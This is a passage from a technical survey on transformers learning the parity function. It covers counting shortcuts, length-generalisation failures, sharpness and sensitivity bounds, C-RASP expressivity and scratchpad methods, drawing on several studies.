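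| Position codes | Layers | Weight sharing | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 8 | No | 60% | 51% |
| Relative | 8 | Yes | 65% | 52% |
| Relative | 40 | No | 55% | 51% |
| Relative | 40 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| Absolute | 8 | No | 49% | 50% |
| Absolute | 8 | Yes | 50% | 52% |
| Absolute | 40 | No | 50% | 51% |
| Absolute | 40 | Yes | 52% | 51% |

The network with 40 shared layers and relative positions could have run Sequential (Relative) on every test string, but it scored only 54%. The 8-layer networks cannot have been processing one bit per layer, because that method handles at most 8 or 9 bits in 8 layers and these networks were perfectly accurate on 20-bit strings.

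Shaw and colleagues conclude that the trained networks behave like the minimal version of Sum + Modulo, which handles longer strings only when their number of ones occurred in training. This description fits the four networks with relative positions. Their breakdown of accuracy by number of ones shows that these four succeeded on longer strings only when the count had occurred in training.

However, the networks with relative positions resemble a lookup table of counts less closely than it sounds. If 56% of the long test strings had familiar counts, as estimated from the trace supervision results, the scores in the table imply that these networks were right on only about 58% to 75% of those strings. Their accuracy also declined as the strings got longer. A pure lookup table of counts would have scored 100% on strings with familiar counts at any length.

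The attention heads may cause the difference. The compiled heads in the trace supervision experiments give every 1 the same weight at all lengths. A trained head with relative positions was never trained on a distance of 30, and if it gives distant bits slightly more or less weight than near ones, the MLP receives a wrong count.

The absolute-position networks did not generalise to longer strings at all, so their results do not favour Sum + Modulo over Sequential (Absolute), which was also close to chance on longer strings. Untrained position codes can disrupt any algorithm, even one that ignores positions, because the network adds them to the vectors that carry the bits. The evidence for counting in this study therefore comes from four of the eight networks.

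### Why accuracy swings between 0% and 100%

Beyond 20 ones, the accuracy of the networks with relative positions swings between 0% and 100% as the number of ones increases. Shaw and colleagues found that this happens because a network always gives the same answer once a string has slightly more ones than any training string. An average accuracy of 50% on unfamiliar counts can therefore come from a constant answer rather than a separate guess on each string.

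If that answer is "odd", the network is right on every string with 21 ones, wrong on every string with 22, and right again at 23. Its accuracy averages about 50% over many counts, although it is not guessing. Anil and colleagues saw accuracy alternate in the same way in their fine-tuned models, which tended to answer 0 or 1 according to whether the string contained many more zeros or many more ones.

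A constant answer is also what a ReLU MLP of fixed size must eventually give as the count grows. (Shaw and colleagues' networks used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, which behaves similarly for large inputs.)

The swing also helps to rule out some alternatives. A network that ignored one particular bit, for example, would be right exactly when that bit was 0. On 35-bit strings, its accuracy would be 20% with 28 ones and about 23% with 27, so it would change gradually with the number of ones rather than alternate.

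Chiang and Cholak's two-layer design would also produce a different pattern if its counting weight were slightly off. With a 2% error, the network would be wrong on every count between about 25 and 75. A constant answer is consistent with a network that has learned which counts are odd over a limited range. But a network could also give a constant answer because unfamiliar strings push its internal values to an extreme, whatever it was computing before.

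### Networks that label every position

Liu and colleagues obtained similar results with more supervision. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random 100-bit strings, drawing new strings throughout training, and gave them the correct running parity at every position, not just at the end.

Parity was one of 19 finite-state machines in the study. For each machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. The best run makes training on parity look more reliable than it was, since training was unstable and accuracy sometimes fell after rising. Still, the result shows that ordinary gradient training can find a shallow solution for 100 bits. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs, even if it is entirely correct.

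Researchers tested what the parity networks had learned by changing the proportion of ones. Each bit in the training strings was equally likely to be one or zero, so fewer than one in a thousand strings had more than 65 ones. As the proportion moved away from one half, the transformers' accuracy fell, while the LSTMs' accuracy remained perfect. A breakdown by number of ones linked the transformers' errors to counts that were rare or absent in training.

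Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 100 bits. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that training covered the positions used in the test, improved accuracy, as did removing position codes. Neither change made the networks reliable. This agrees with Ruoss and colleagues' result and with the 30-bit experiment, in which untrained positions could not have caused the errors.

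Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to what the transformer computes. An LSTM only has to store the parity machine's state, and both states are common in any training set. A shallow transformer may instead count the ones, which the task doesn't require, and its accuracy then depends on how well the training strings cover the possible counts. If so, it should also make occasional errors on strings of the training length that have an unusual number of ones.

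The labels at every position may have made learning easier than in the standard parity task, which labels only the last position. When Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the labels in a task of rearranging five objects, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while LSTMs were hardly affected. They did not report this test for parity.

### Equal losses, different behaviour on longer strings

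For parity, a model's loss on held-out strings from the training range gives almost no information about how well it handles longer strings. Developers normally choose between training runs by comparing this loss. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The runs reached roughly the same loss on the training lengths, but their accuracy on other lengths differed widely.

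The differences between Shaw and colleagues' configurations are hard to interpret because learning rate and batch size alone can produce differences between networks that look equally good in training. The network with eight shared layers scored 65%, for example, and the one without sharing scored 60%. No network in the table scored above chance on unfamiliar counts, which is firmer evidence than the ranking.

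Loss on long strings is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trained a transformer on parity with strings of up to 16 bits, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. They compared each copy's accuracy with its perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the correct answers. On held-out strings of the lengths seen in training, more accurate copies tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

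Their explanation is that perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose a network always gives its chosen answer a probability of $c$ and is right in a share $a$ of cases. The logarithm of its perplexity is

$$-a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A network that is right half the time with 60% confidence has a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. One that is right 60% of the time with 99% confidence has a much worse loss, 1.85, because each confident mistake adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the total before averaging. During training on short strings, the network grows more confident because its answers are increasingly correct. On 128-bit strings, it can stay as confident while being less accurate.

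The test strings in this experiment also had far more ones than the training strings. If they were uniformly random, they had 64 ones on average, and practically none had 16 or fewer. Even a network that counted perfectly would have faced counts it had not seen in training, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the saved copies had learned to count.

### Fewer layers or fewer rules

If trained transformers do lean towards counting, program size, measured by the number of rules in ALTA, does not explain why. Sequential (Relative) has 7 rules and Sum + Modulo has 31 for counts up to 20, yet the networks behave more like Sum + Modulo. By this measure, parity is a counterexample to the proposal in other work that transformers learn the shortest program that fits their training data.

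Shaw and colleagues note that the number of layers an algorithm needs better predicts which one training finds. Sum + Modulo needs one layer, while Sequential (Relative) needs about 20 for the longest training strings. They suggest that training may favour algorithms that need few layers.

Their experiments on SCAN, a task that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, support this. Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that solves SCAN by parsing the command one step at a time, which takes up to 512 layers. They then trained ordinary transformers with between 2 and 256 layers in each of their two halves. All of them fitted the training examples but did poorly on the difficult test sets. On outputs longer than those in training, the accuracy of models with shared weights and relative positions fell from 11% with two layers per half to 5% with 256. Training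 did not produce the step-by-step solution even in models with enough layers for it.

Sum + Modulo fits all strings of up to 20 bits with one layer, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. If training favoured solutions with the fewest layers, it would therefore find one that fails on some longer inputs.

The hypothesis rests on two tasks and on hand-written programs, which may not be the simplest ones available to a trained network. The comparison of rules is also weaker evidence than it seems. A network with 2,048 hidden units in each MLP has ample room for 31 rules, so the larger table may be almost no disadvantage. Zhu and Chiang instead measure how quickly the share of weights that solves a task shrinks with length, and find that networks generalise worse when it shrinks faster. But their transformers have only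 one layer, which rules out a choice between shallow and deep algorithms.

Other evidence suggests that training does not generally prefer the shallowest method. Li and colleagues trained some of their language models to track rearrangements of only three objects. In principle, a transformer can solve this version with a fixed number of layers, however long the series is, by tracking one quantity modulo 2 and another modulo 3. None of the models showed signs of using this method, and they merged rearrangements in pairs instead. This evidence is limited, because seven rounds of merging are enough for the 100 rearrangements in the experiment, and the fixed-depth method might have needed as many layers or a very wide MLP.

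### Looking inside trained networks

Anil and colleagues and Shaw and colleagues inferred from networks' errors that the networks were counting. Different computations can produce the same errors, so this inference would be much stronger if someone found the count inside a network and showed that changing it changed the answer. Liu and colleagues took a first step by plotting attention patterns. On a task about moving left and right along a row of cells, they found heads that attend evenly to all earlier positions, as a counting head would. They offer counting only as a possible explanation for parity, and they say they do not claim that their trained networks match the constructions in their proofs.

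The closest related evidence comes from majority, which shares parity's counting step but not its alternation. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for turning a trained transformer into a readable program in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first rewrite the network as a very long program with the same behaviour, which is possible if a simple linear operation can replace its layer normalisation. They then delete every part whose removal hardly changes the output. They count the method as successful if the remaining program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

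The initial program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had more than 16 million lines, which pruning reduced to three. The pruned program averages over the whole string to get the proportion of each character, then outputs the character with the largest proportion. The network for majority, the two-character version of this task, yielded the same program. Standard training can therefore produce a head that counts by averaging, at least when the next step is a simple comparison.

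It is doubtful that a parity network contains an equally tidy program. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. Their method for converting networks into programs worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalised to longer inputs, and for none of the three on which they did not. On formal languages, it worked for 9 of the 14 that generalised and none of the 3 that did not. Some of the networks that failed to generalise could be converted if the program only had to match them on the training lengths, but others could not be converted even then. A transformer that fails on long bit strings may therefore be running a count-and-look-up procedure with missing entries, or combining partial cues that give the right answers on short strings.

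Li and colleagues found something closer to a parity calculation as part of a different task. Their models, mostly versions of a 160-million-parameter language model called Pythia, had to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of a series of rearrangements. A rearrangement is even or odd depending on the number of swaps it takes, and the parity of the whole series is the parity of the number of odd rearrangements in it. Knowing this parity excludes half of the possible final arrangements, 3 of 6 for three objects and 60 of 120 for five, but does not determine which of the rest is correct.

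The researchers examined the models using probing and activation patching. For probing, they trained a simple classifier to read the arrangement or its parity from the vectors at each layer. For activation patching, they ran a model on two series that differed only in the first rearrangement. At a chosen layer, they copied the vectors at every position up to a chosen one from one run into the other, then checked whether the answer changed to match the run the vectors came from. A step-by-step algorithm, pairwise merging and a fixed-depth algorithm would each produce a different pattern of layers and positions at which copying changes the answer.

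The models fell into two groups. In some, merging appeared to produce the whole answer, and the classifier could recover the parity only from the last layer or not at all. In the others, the classifier could recover the parity from early or middle layers, and merging then supplied the rest of the answer. The early layers of these models contained what Li and colleagues call parity heads, which attend to the odd rearrangements, just as the head in Sum + Modulo attends to the ones.

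Both groups of models were accurate up to roughly the length of the training sequences, then got worse quickly. In models with parity heads, the parity stayed correct for somewhat longer than the full arrangement. Models that relied on merging alone usually generalised better. Here too, the patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm. Li and colleagues stress that the actual mechanisms may be more complicated, and finding a head that attends to the odd permutations does not show how later layers turn their number into a parity.

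The mechanism also varied between runs that differed only in the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two groups. Pythia models tended to rely on merging alone if they had been pretrained on text, and to use parity if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could push them towards the parity method by first training them to predict only the parity. If the choice of algorithm on the parity task itself varies in the same way, examining one trained network would not show which algorithm the others use.

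One study, *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), examines a parity network's internal states directly, but the network is a looped transformer. It repeats its layers more times for longer strings, so it can take one step per bit. The study records the vector at the answer position after each repetition and tests whether these vectors form a small number of clusters that act as discrete states. The test uses 256 strings of alternating bits to build a table that assigns a parity to each cluster.

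## Why standard training misses a solution that works at every length

Researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity at every length, but standard training has not found one. One possible reason is that the weights of such a solution must be extremely precise, which could explain why a network may fail to learn parity on long strings even when it trains on them. Another is that simpler computations also fit every short string but go wrong once a string has more ones, which could explain why a network may learn parity on short strings and then fail on longer ones.

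### Large weights or strong amplification

Hahn proved that changing one bit of a long string has little effect on the vectors at other positions. A transformer that computes parity has to turn this small effect into the opposite answer. Hahn and Rofin show that this takes large weights, strong amplification in layer normalisation, or both.

Layer normalisation amplifies a vector most when its entries are almost equal. For an input $x$, Hahn and Rofin take the largest magnification at any position in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results across layers. Call the product $B(x)$. A second quantity, $C$, measures the size of the weights and grows exponentially with the attention weights after the first layer. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a correction that vanishes on long inputs, the average over all strings of length $n$ satisfies

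$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \gtrsim \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity. The right-hand side is $\sqrt{n}$ for parity, roughly constant for majority, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the first-bit function. A parity network therefore needs ever larger weights or more amplification as strings get longer, while the other two functions need neither.

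Earlier bounds of this kind held for every input. They implied that transformers should struggle to read even the first bit of a long string, although transformers learn to do so. Hahn and Rofin averaged over inputs, which let them leave the first layer's attention scores out of $C$. A first-layer head can therefore focus sharply on one position without increasing $C$.

The inequality does not rule out parity at practical lengths. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ in the normalisation formula, two normalisations can together magnify a difference about 100,000 times, so $B(x)^2$ can reach about $10^{10}$, while $\sqrt{n}$ is only 1,000 for a string of a million bits.

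### Small changes to the weights destroy the function

Strong amplification makes a solution fragile because it magnifies errors along with the signal. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network, the inputs to the last normalisation are $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for $n = 1{,}000$. If a slight change to the weights adds $10^{-4}$ to one of these inputs, the normalisation magnifies an error far larger than the signal.

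Hahn and Rofin prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers has this problem if it computes a highly sensitive function. They measure fragility by sharpness, the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction. If $T_\theta(x)$ is the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$ (leaving out the position codes), the sharpness is

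$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\right)^2.$$

For a transformer that outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$, the theorem gives

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} L_{\rho,n} \;\geq\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. If the outputs can lie anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$, the first term on the right is half as large. The theorem requires vectors with more than 12 entries per layer of depth. Ordinary language models easily meet this condition. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries.

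For parity, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ is 1 at every length, so the mean squared change is at least about 1. A network that answered 0 on every string, halfway between odd and even, would have the same error. At 101 bits, the ratio is about 0.08 for majority and 0.01 for the first bit, and both tend to 0 on longer strings. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out solutions for these two functions that tolerate small changes.

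A small enough change to the network may do no harm at a fixed length, but for any size of change, however small, there is a length beyond which the altered network no longer computes parity.

The proof relies on strong amplification being rare. Strong amplification requires almost equal entries, and a random change to the weights nearly always makes the entries less equal. The altered network then amplifies only moderately, so by the earlier inequality its average sensitivity cannot grow much faster than $\sqrt{n}$. A function with such low sensitivity is far from parity on average. Multiplying the first layer's attention scores by $\log n$, which helps transformers read a single bit from a long string, does not help here.

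Training never sets weights with perfect precision, so even a network that had found a correct algorithm would be expected to fail on long enough strings. The proof also implies that highly sensitive transformers occupy only a small part of the space of weights, which agrees with the earlier observation that randomly initialised transformers tend to compute functions of low sensitivity.

### Sharpness in trained networks

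Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions on encoders, which are transformers without a causal mask. They trained the networks on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. Each network saw strings of a single length between 4 and 30, with ten runs for each function and length. To measure sharpness, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other three functions.

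They discarded runs that did not learn the task, so the experiment shows how sharp the solutions are when training finds them, but not how often training fails to find one.

Training with different learning rates and levels of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights) produced parity networks with different combinations of weight size and amplification. Networks with smaller weights had more amplification, as the inequality predicts, and longer strings required more of the two combined. For the other functions, string length did not visibly affect this trade-off.

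Hahn and Rofin also tracked sharpness during training on 25-bit parity, averaging over 39 successful runs. Sharpness jumped exactly when the loss fell to zero. Amplification rose slightly but abruptly during learning. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and amplification grew exponentially to compensate. Sharpness later declined but did not return to zero.

Hahn and Rofin also tested what transformers learn when several functions fit the training data. They generated random functions of 10 bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and used it to label all of them. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 labels also had flatter solutions for these functions than for the originals. If the training data for parity were incomplete, this bias towards less sensitive functions would lead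 to the wrong one.

Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theory has limits. It concerns the limit of very long inputs and gives no length at which parity becomes hard. It covers encoders that produce a single output and leaves open whether causal masks change the result. It describes the loss landscape, not the path that training takes through it, so it does not prove that gradient descent must miss a sharp solution. Training found sharp solutions at up to 30 bits in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues' networks learned parity at 100 bits with a label at every position.

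### What a learner can carry over from short strings

The sharpness experiments tested each network at the length it was trained on. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies which functions a learner can extend from short inputs to longer ones. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language meant to capture the computations that causal transformers learn in a way that generalises to longer inputs. Using C-RASP makes an earlier conjecture about a related language, RASP-L, precise enough to prove results about.

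A C-RASP program is a fixed list of instructions, each of which computes a truth value or a count at every position. The program can:

- check which symbol is at the current position;
- count the positions up to the current one that meet a condition;
- add, subtract and compare counts, or choose between two of them;
- combine truth values with AND and NOT.

A program can also use positions in two limited ways. It can check where a position falls in a repeating cycle, such as whether it is odd or even, and it can look back a fixed distance, such as one place to the left. Its output is the last truth value it computes at the final position.

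Majority takes three instructions, which count the ones, count the zeros and compare the two counts. Parity is harder because C-RASP cannot take a remainder. A program can check whether the number of ones is 1, 3, 5 and so on, but only for a finite list of numbers. The program also cannot update a running parity along the string, because each instruction can use only the results of earlier instructions.

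To prove that no cleverer program exists, Huang and colleagues begin with strings that contain only ones and programs that use no position information. On such a string, the number of ones up to position $i$ is $i$. A comparison such as $3i - 7 \geq 0$ therefore changes its truth value at most once as $i$ increases.

A later instruction can count the positions where this comparison holds. Let $m$ be a position after which the comparison no longer changes. From there on, the new count either grows by one at every position or stops growing. Any comparison between counts of this kind therefore has the form

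$$(i - m)\,c_1 + c_2 \geq c,$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c$ do not depend on $i$. The left-hand side is again a straight line, so this comparison also becomes constant. The same argument applies to counts of these comparisons, and so on through the finitely many levels of the program. Beyond some length, the program gives the same answer for every string of ones, whether their number is odd or even.

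Position information would break this argument, because a program that can tell odd positions from even ones can tell whether a string of ones has even length. Huang and colleagues therefore replace each 1 with a block of $s$ zeros, a 1, and $s-1$ zeros, where $s$ is a multiple of every cycle length in the program and larger than every fixed distance. If the program checks only whether a position is odd or even and what its left neighbour is, $s = 2$ works and each block is 0010. In 00100010, both ones are at odd positions and have zeros around them, so position information no longer helps to count them. A C-RASP program for parity would then yield a position-free program that tells an even number of blocks from an odd one, which the first part of the proof rules out.

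A theorem about an idealised learner connects C-RASP to training. For each $n$, the learner considers transformers with room for $n$ tokens that are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, and selects one whose complexity is close to the minimum. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention between distant positions that depends on the positions alone. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for all sufficiently large $n$ the selected transformer is correct on inputs of up to $n$ tokens. This holds because only finitely many algorithms stay below a given complexity and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so the training inputs rule out all the wrong ones once $n$ is large enough.

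The theorem does not imply that the learner must fail on parity. Huang and colleagues do prove that the learner fails on functions outside a certain class when test inputs may be much longer than training inputs, but this class contains C-RASP and may be larger. They show that a function lies outside the class using an argument about two people exchanging bits, and this argument cannot show that parity lies outside it.

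Their experiments support the connection more strongly than the theorem does. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150, using 17 regular languages and eight algorithmic tasks, including parity. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers with absolute position codes generalised to longer inputs on the 13 languages with programs but not on the other four, and C-RASP also predicted the results on the algorithmic tasks. Membership in the circuit class AC⁰ predicted generalisation less well, because transformers failed on some languages in AC⁰ and succeeded on majority, which is outside it.

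### The share of weights that solve the task

Zhu and Chiang instead ask how common correct solutions are. They measure the normalised exact-solution volume, the share of a one-layer transformer's possible weights that solves a task at length $n$. This share stays roughly constant for the task of returning the first bit, but shrinks as $1/(n \log n)$ for majority and as $1/n^3$ for index, the task of returning the bit at a given position. Going from 51 to 511 bits would thus reduce the share by a factor of about 16 for majority and 1,000 for index.

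For parity, the volume is zero on long strings (10 bits or more with eight hidden units) because the architecture has no solution at those lengths. The result therefore does not measure how hard a solution is to find where one exists. Deeper networks do have solutions, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer shows, but Zhu and Chiang leave the volume for such networks to future work.

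The best evidence that volume matters comes from index. A correct solution requires two combinations of weights to be close to zero, one within a range of order $1/n^2$ and the other within $1/n$, so the volume of correct solutions shrinks as $1/n^3$. Among 100 trained networks, those that came closer to meeting these requirements tended to do better on longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang then changed the attention formula to remove the stricter requirement. With this change, the volume shrank only as $1/n$, and accuracy at 511 bits rose from 60% to 85%.

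Volume did not always predict accuracy. For majority, adding sine-wave position codes makes the volume shrink much faster, as $1/(n^3 \log n)$, yet networks with these codes scored 87.5% on the longest strings, compared with 82.6% without them. One possible reason is that the measure treats all possible weights as equally likely, while initialisation and optimisation can favour regions where solutions are unusually common or rare.

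### Bounds with and without intermediate steps

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use flatness to bound a transformer's error on new strings. Any function of a bit string is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. For functions with $\omega$ such subsets of $D$ bits each, they construct a transformer by hand. Attention averages the bits of each subset, an MLP looks up the subset's parity from that average, and a second attention layer adds up the results. Full parity has one subset containing all the bits, and the construction is much like Sum + Modulo.

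The averages for neighbouring counts are $1/D$ apart, so the MLP's output has to change more steeply as $D$ grows. Small errors in the weights then have larger effects, and the bound on the construction's sharpness grows as $\omega D^3$.

Lintilhac and Shaikh next assume that a learner fits all its training data with their construction or another solution that has no larger weights and no greater sharpness. They apply a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a model's error on new data according to how well the model tolerates random changes to its weights.

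For parity of $T$ bits in a single pass, $D = T$, and the exponent in the error bound grows at least in proportion to $T$. If the model writes out the running parity after every bit, each step only computes the parity of two bits, the previous running parity and the new bit. The error of the whole chain is at most $T$ times the error of one step. Lintilhac and Shaikh conclude that the bound grows exponentially with length without intermediate steps, but only linearly with them. The linear rate holds only if we ignore some terms in the exponent that also depend on $T$.

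A looser upper bound does not prove that learning parity in a single pass is harder. The bounds also apply only to new strings of the same length as the training strings, so they do not explain why a network trained on 20 bits fails on 40. They are most relevant when the training set is small, and matter less in experiments that generate new strings throughout training.

The accompanying experiments used 8,192 training strings of 20 bits and subsets of one to five bits. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the subset size $D$, and the networks could not be made to learn subsets larger than $D = 5$. The learned solutions had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the construction's, so the main assumption held for these subsets, which are far smaller than the full 20 bits.

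Hahn and Rofin also found evidence in favour of intermediate steps. They trained a transformer to predict the running parity one step at a time, a task whose average sensitivity per step stays bounded at any length. Sharpness stayed low and rose little with length, even at around 300 bits.

### Where the explanations disagree

Shaw and colleagues' networks failed as soon as the number of ones was slightly above the training range, and always gave the same answer beyond that point. A C-RASP program that checks a finite list of odd counts would do the same. This suggests that the networks had learned a different computation rather than an imprecise version of the right one. If sharpness were the main obstacle to length generalisation, the networks might have been close to a correct solution and failed only on much longer strings.

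The explanations also predict different results for other tasks. In the table, sensitivity is the average number of positions where a change could alter the answer. For the index task, it counts only the data bits. The "last letter" task is to decide whether the last letter other than "e" in a string of the letters a, b and e is "b".

| Task | Sensitivity | C-RASP program | Volume for one layer | Longer inputs |
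|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | Yes | Constant | Correct |
| Majority | About $\sqrt{n}$ | Yes | $1/(n \log n)$ | Mostly correct |
| Index | 1 | Not determined | $1/n^3$ | Mostly fails |
| Last letter | About 1.5 | No | Not calculated | Fails |
| Parity | $n$ | No | 0 for large $n$ | Fails |

The Last letter task has low sensitivity because usually only the final few letters matter. Hahn and Rofin's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect transformers to struggle with it, but those in Huang and colleagues' experiments failed to generalise to longer inputs, as C-RASP predicts. Length generalisation can thus fail without high sensitivity, and C-RASP is the better predictor across tasks.

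But the C-RASP argument does not work for transformers without a causal mask. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when, at more than half of its ones, the ones up to and including that point outnumber the ones after it. In 11111 they do so at the last three of the five ones, while in 1111 they do so at only the last two of the four, which is exactly half. A C-RASP program cannot use this rule because it counts only backwards from each position. Huang and colleagues note that a related language that can count over the whole string does express parity.

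An encoder can attend in both directions, yet Chiang and Cholak could not train one to compute parity. Sensitivity may explain why. Hahn and Rofin point out that the rule places one majority vote inside another. Each vote has an average sensitivity of about $\sqrt{n}$, and their combined sensitivity reaches $n$. Transformers learn to take a majority and to compare positions, but have difficulty learning to combine the two.

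Both explanations apply only to networks whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. Hahn and Rofin's theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, and a C-RASP program has a fixed number of instructions. The sequential algorithm needs one layer per bit, so neither result explains why Shaw and colleagues' 40-layer networks failed to learn it for strings of up to 40 bits.

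## Writing the running parity out as text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. It can therefore run the sequential algorithm without a layer for every bit, by writing down the running parity after each step. Researchers call such written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought. For the input 0101 the scratchpad is 0110, and its last token is the answer:

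| Step | Input bit | Previous token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* to point out that each new token depends only on one input bit and the previous token. The network runs through all its layers once per token, so a string of $n$ bits gets $n$ passes, and each pass has to compute only one exclusive-or. Zhou and colleagues describe this as unrolling a loop, which replaces one prediction that takes $n$ sequential steps with $n$ predictions that take one step each.

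Short strings already contain all four combinations of input bit and previous parity, so they cover every case of the update rule, as they do for the Sequential (Relative) program. Each step also has low sensitivity, which is consistent with the flat solutions that Hahn and Rofin found.

Mistakes do carry forward, however. One wrong step reverses every later running parity until a second mistake reverses them back. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the final answer is correct with probability

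$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2e)^n\right),$$

while the whole scratchpad is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% per step, these are 72% and 67% at 40 bits, and 51% and 13% at 200 bits. Some studies score only the final answer and others require every token to be right, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Finding the next input bit

The harder part is finding the right input bit. Suppose the $n$ bits come first, then an equals sign, then the scratchpad. When the network is about to write the $k$-th running parity, it is at position $n+k$, and the bit it needs is at position $k$, exactly $n$ places back. This distance is the same at every step, but it grows with the length of the string. A network trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never fetched a bit from 40 places back.

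Copying a bit string needs the same lookups without the exclusive-or, and transformers have trouble with that too. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to copy sequences of only two symbols, and the networks failed on sequences longer than those in training. Networks trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly when no symbol was repeated within a sequence. Without repeats, the network can use an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. In a bit string the current token occurs in many places, so the network has to keep track of positions instead.

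A two-layer transformer can find the next bit to read by subtraction. Its first layer finds the marker at the end of the input, which gives the length of the string. Subtracting that length from the current position gives the step number, and a head in the second layer attends to the bit with that number. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) call a head that fetches the next input this way an iteration head, in a study of the same name. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), the study shows that two layers are enough for a restricted class of step-by-step algorithms that includes parity, but has no results on longer inputs. The subtraction is a likely weak point on such inputs. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network that has learned to do arithmetic with position codes on 20 tokens will probably fail to do it on 50.

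### Fine-tuning on scratchpads

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned their language models on scratchpads in the 0110 format and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. The models were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer strings, much as they had without scratchpads.

One possible cause was that the models had no training on long distances. Another was the end-of-output token, since earlier work had found that models trained on short outputs tend to stop too soon. To remove both causes, Anil and colleagues padded the bits and the scratchpad with dummy tokens, so that every example had the same number of tokens and every step was equally far from its bit. This helped, but the models still had serious trouble with longer strings. The position codes may be part of the reason. They sort distances into bins, so a fixed distance doesn't identify a single bit when several fall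 into the same bin.

On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even at early steps that they got right on short strings, so the errors did not come only from the number of steps. Anil and colleagues concluded that irrelevant tokens were interfering with the attention heads. They tested this by hiding the input bits that the next step did not need, the earlier scratchpad tokens, or both. With both hidden, the models generalised perfectly to longer strings. The irrelevant input bits did more harm than the irrelevant scratchpad tokens.

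Hiding the right tokens shows that the models had learned the exclusive-or but were applying it to the wrong bits. It doesn't fix the problem, because choosing which tokens to hide requires knowing which bit comes next.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A larger model did better without any fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about a coin that starts heads up. Named people in turn either flip the coin or don't, and the solution states which side is up after each person. The prompt contained a few worked examples, typically with four people each. Given these examples, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters wrote solutions for as many as 20 people, with accuracy well above chance.

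Fine-tuning this model on scratchpads without examples in the prompt improved its accuracy on short stories but reduced it on long ones. Fine-tuning with worked examples in every prompt improved accuracy on both. The error rate per step then stayed roughly constant through the scratchpad, whereas without the examples it rose abruptly at lengths not seen in training.

The benefit seems to depend on what the model could do before fine-tuning. When Anil and colleagues replaced the story with a more artificial format, on which the pretrained model did poorly, fine-tuning with examples no longer helped with longer inputs. The story may also make it easier for the model to keep its place. Every sentence has a number and a name, and the solution repeats both. After writing "Ward", the model can find Ward in the question and read the next sentence, as it would when copying a sequence in which no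 item appears twice.

In an earlier version of the coin task, Wei and colleagues used written steps for the sum-and-modulo algorithm instead, adding up the flips and then deciding whether the total was odd or even. Their test problems had at most four flips.

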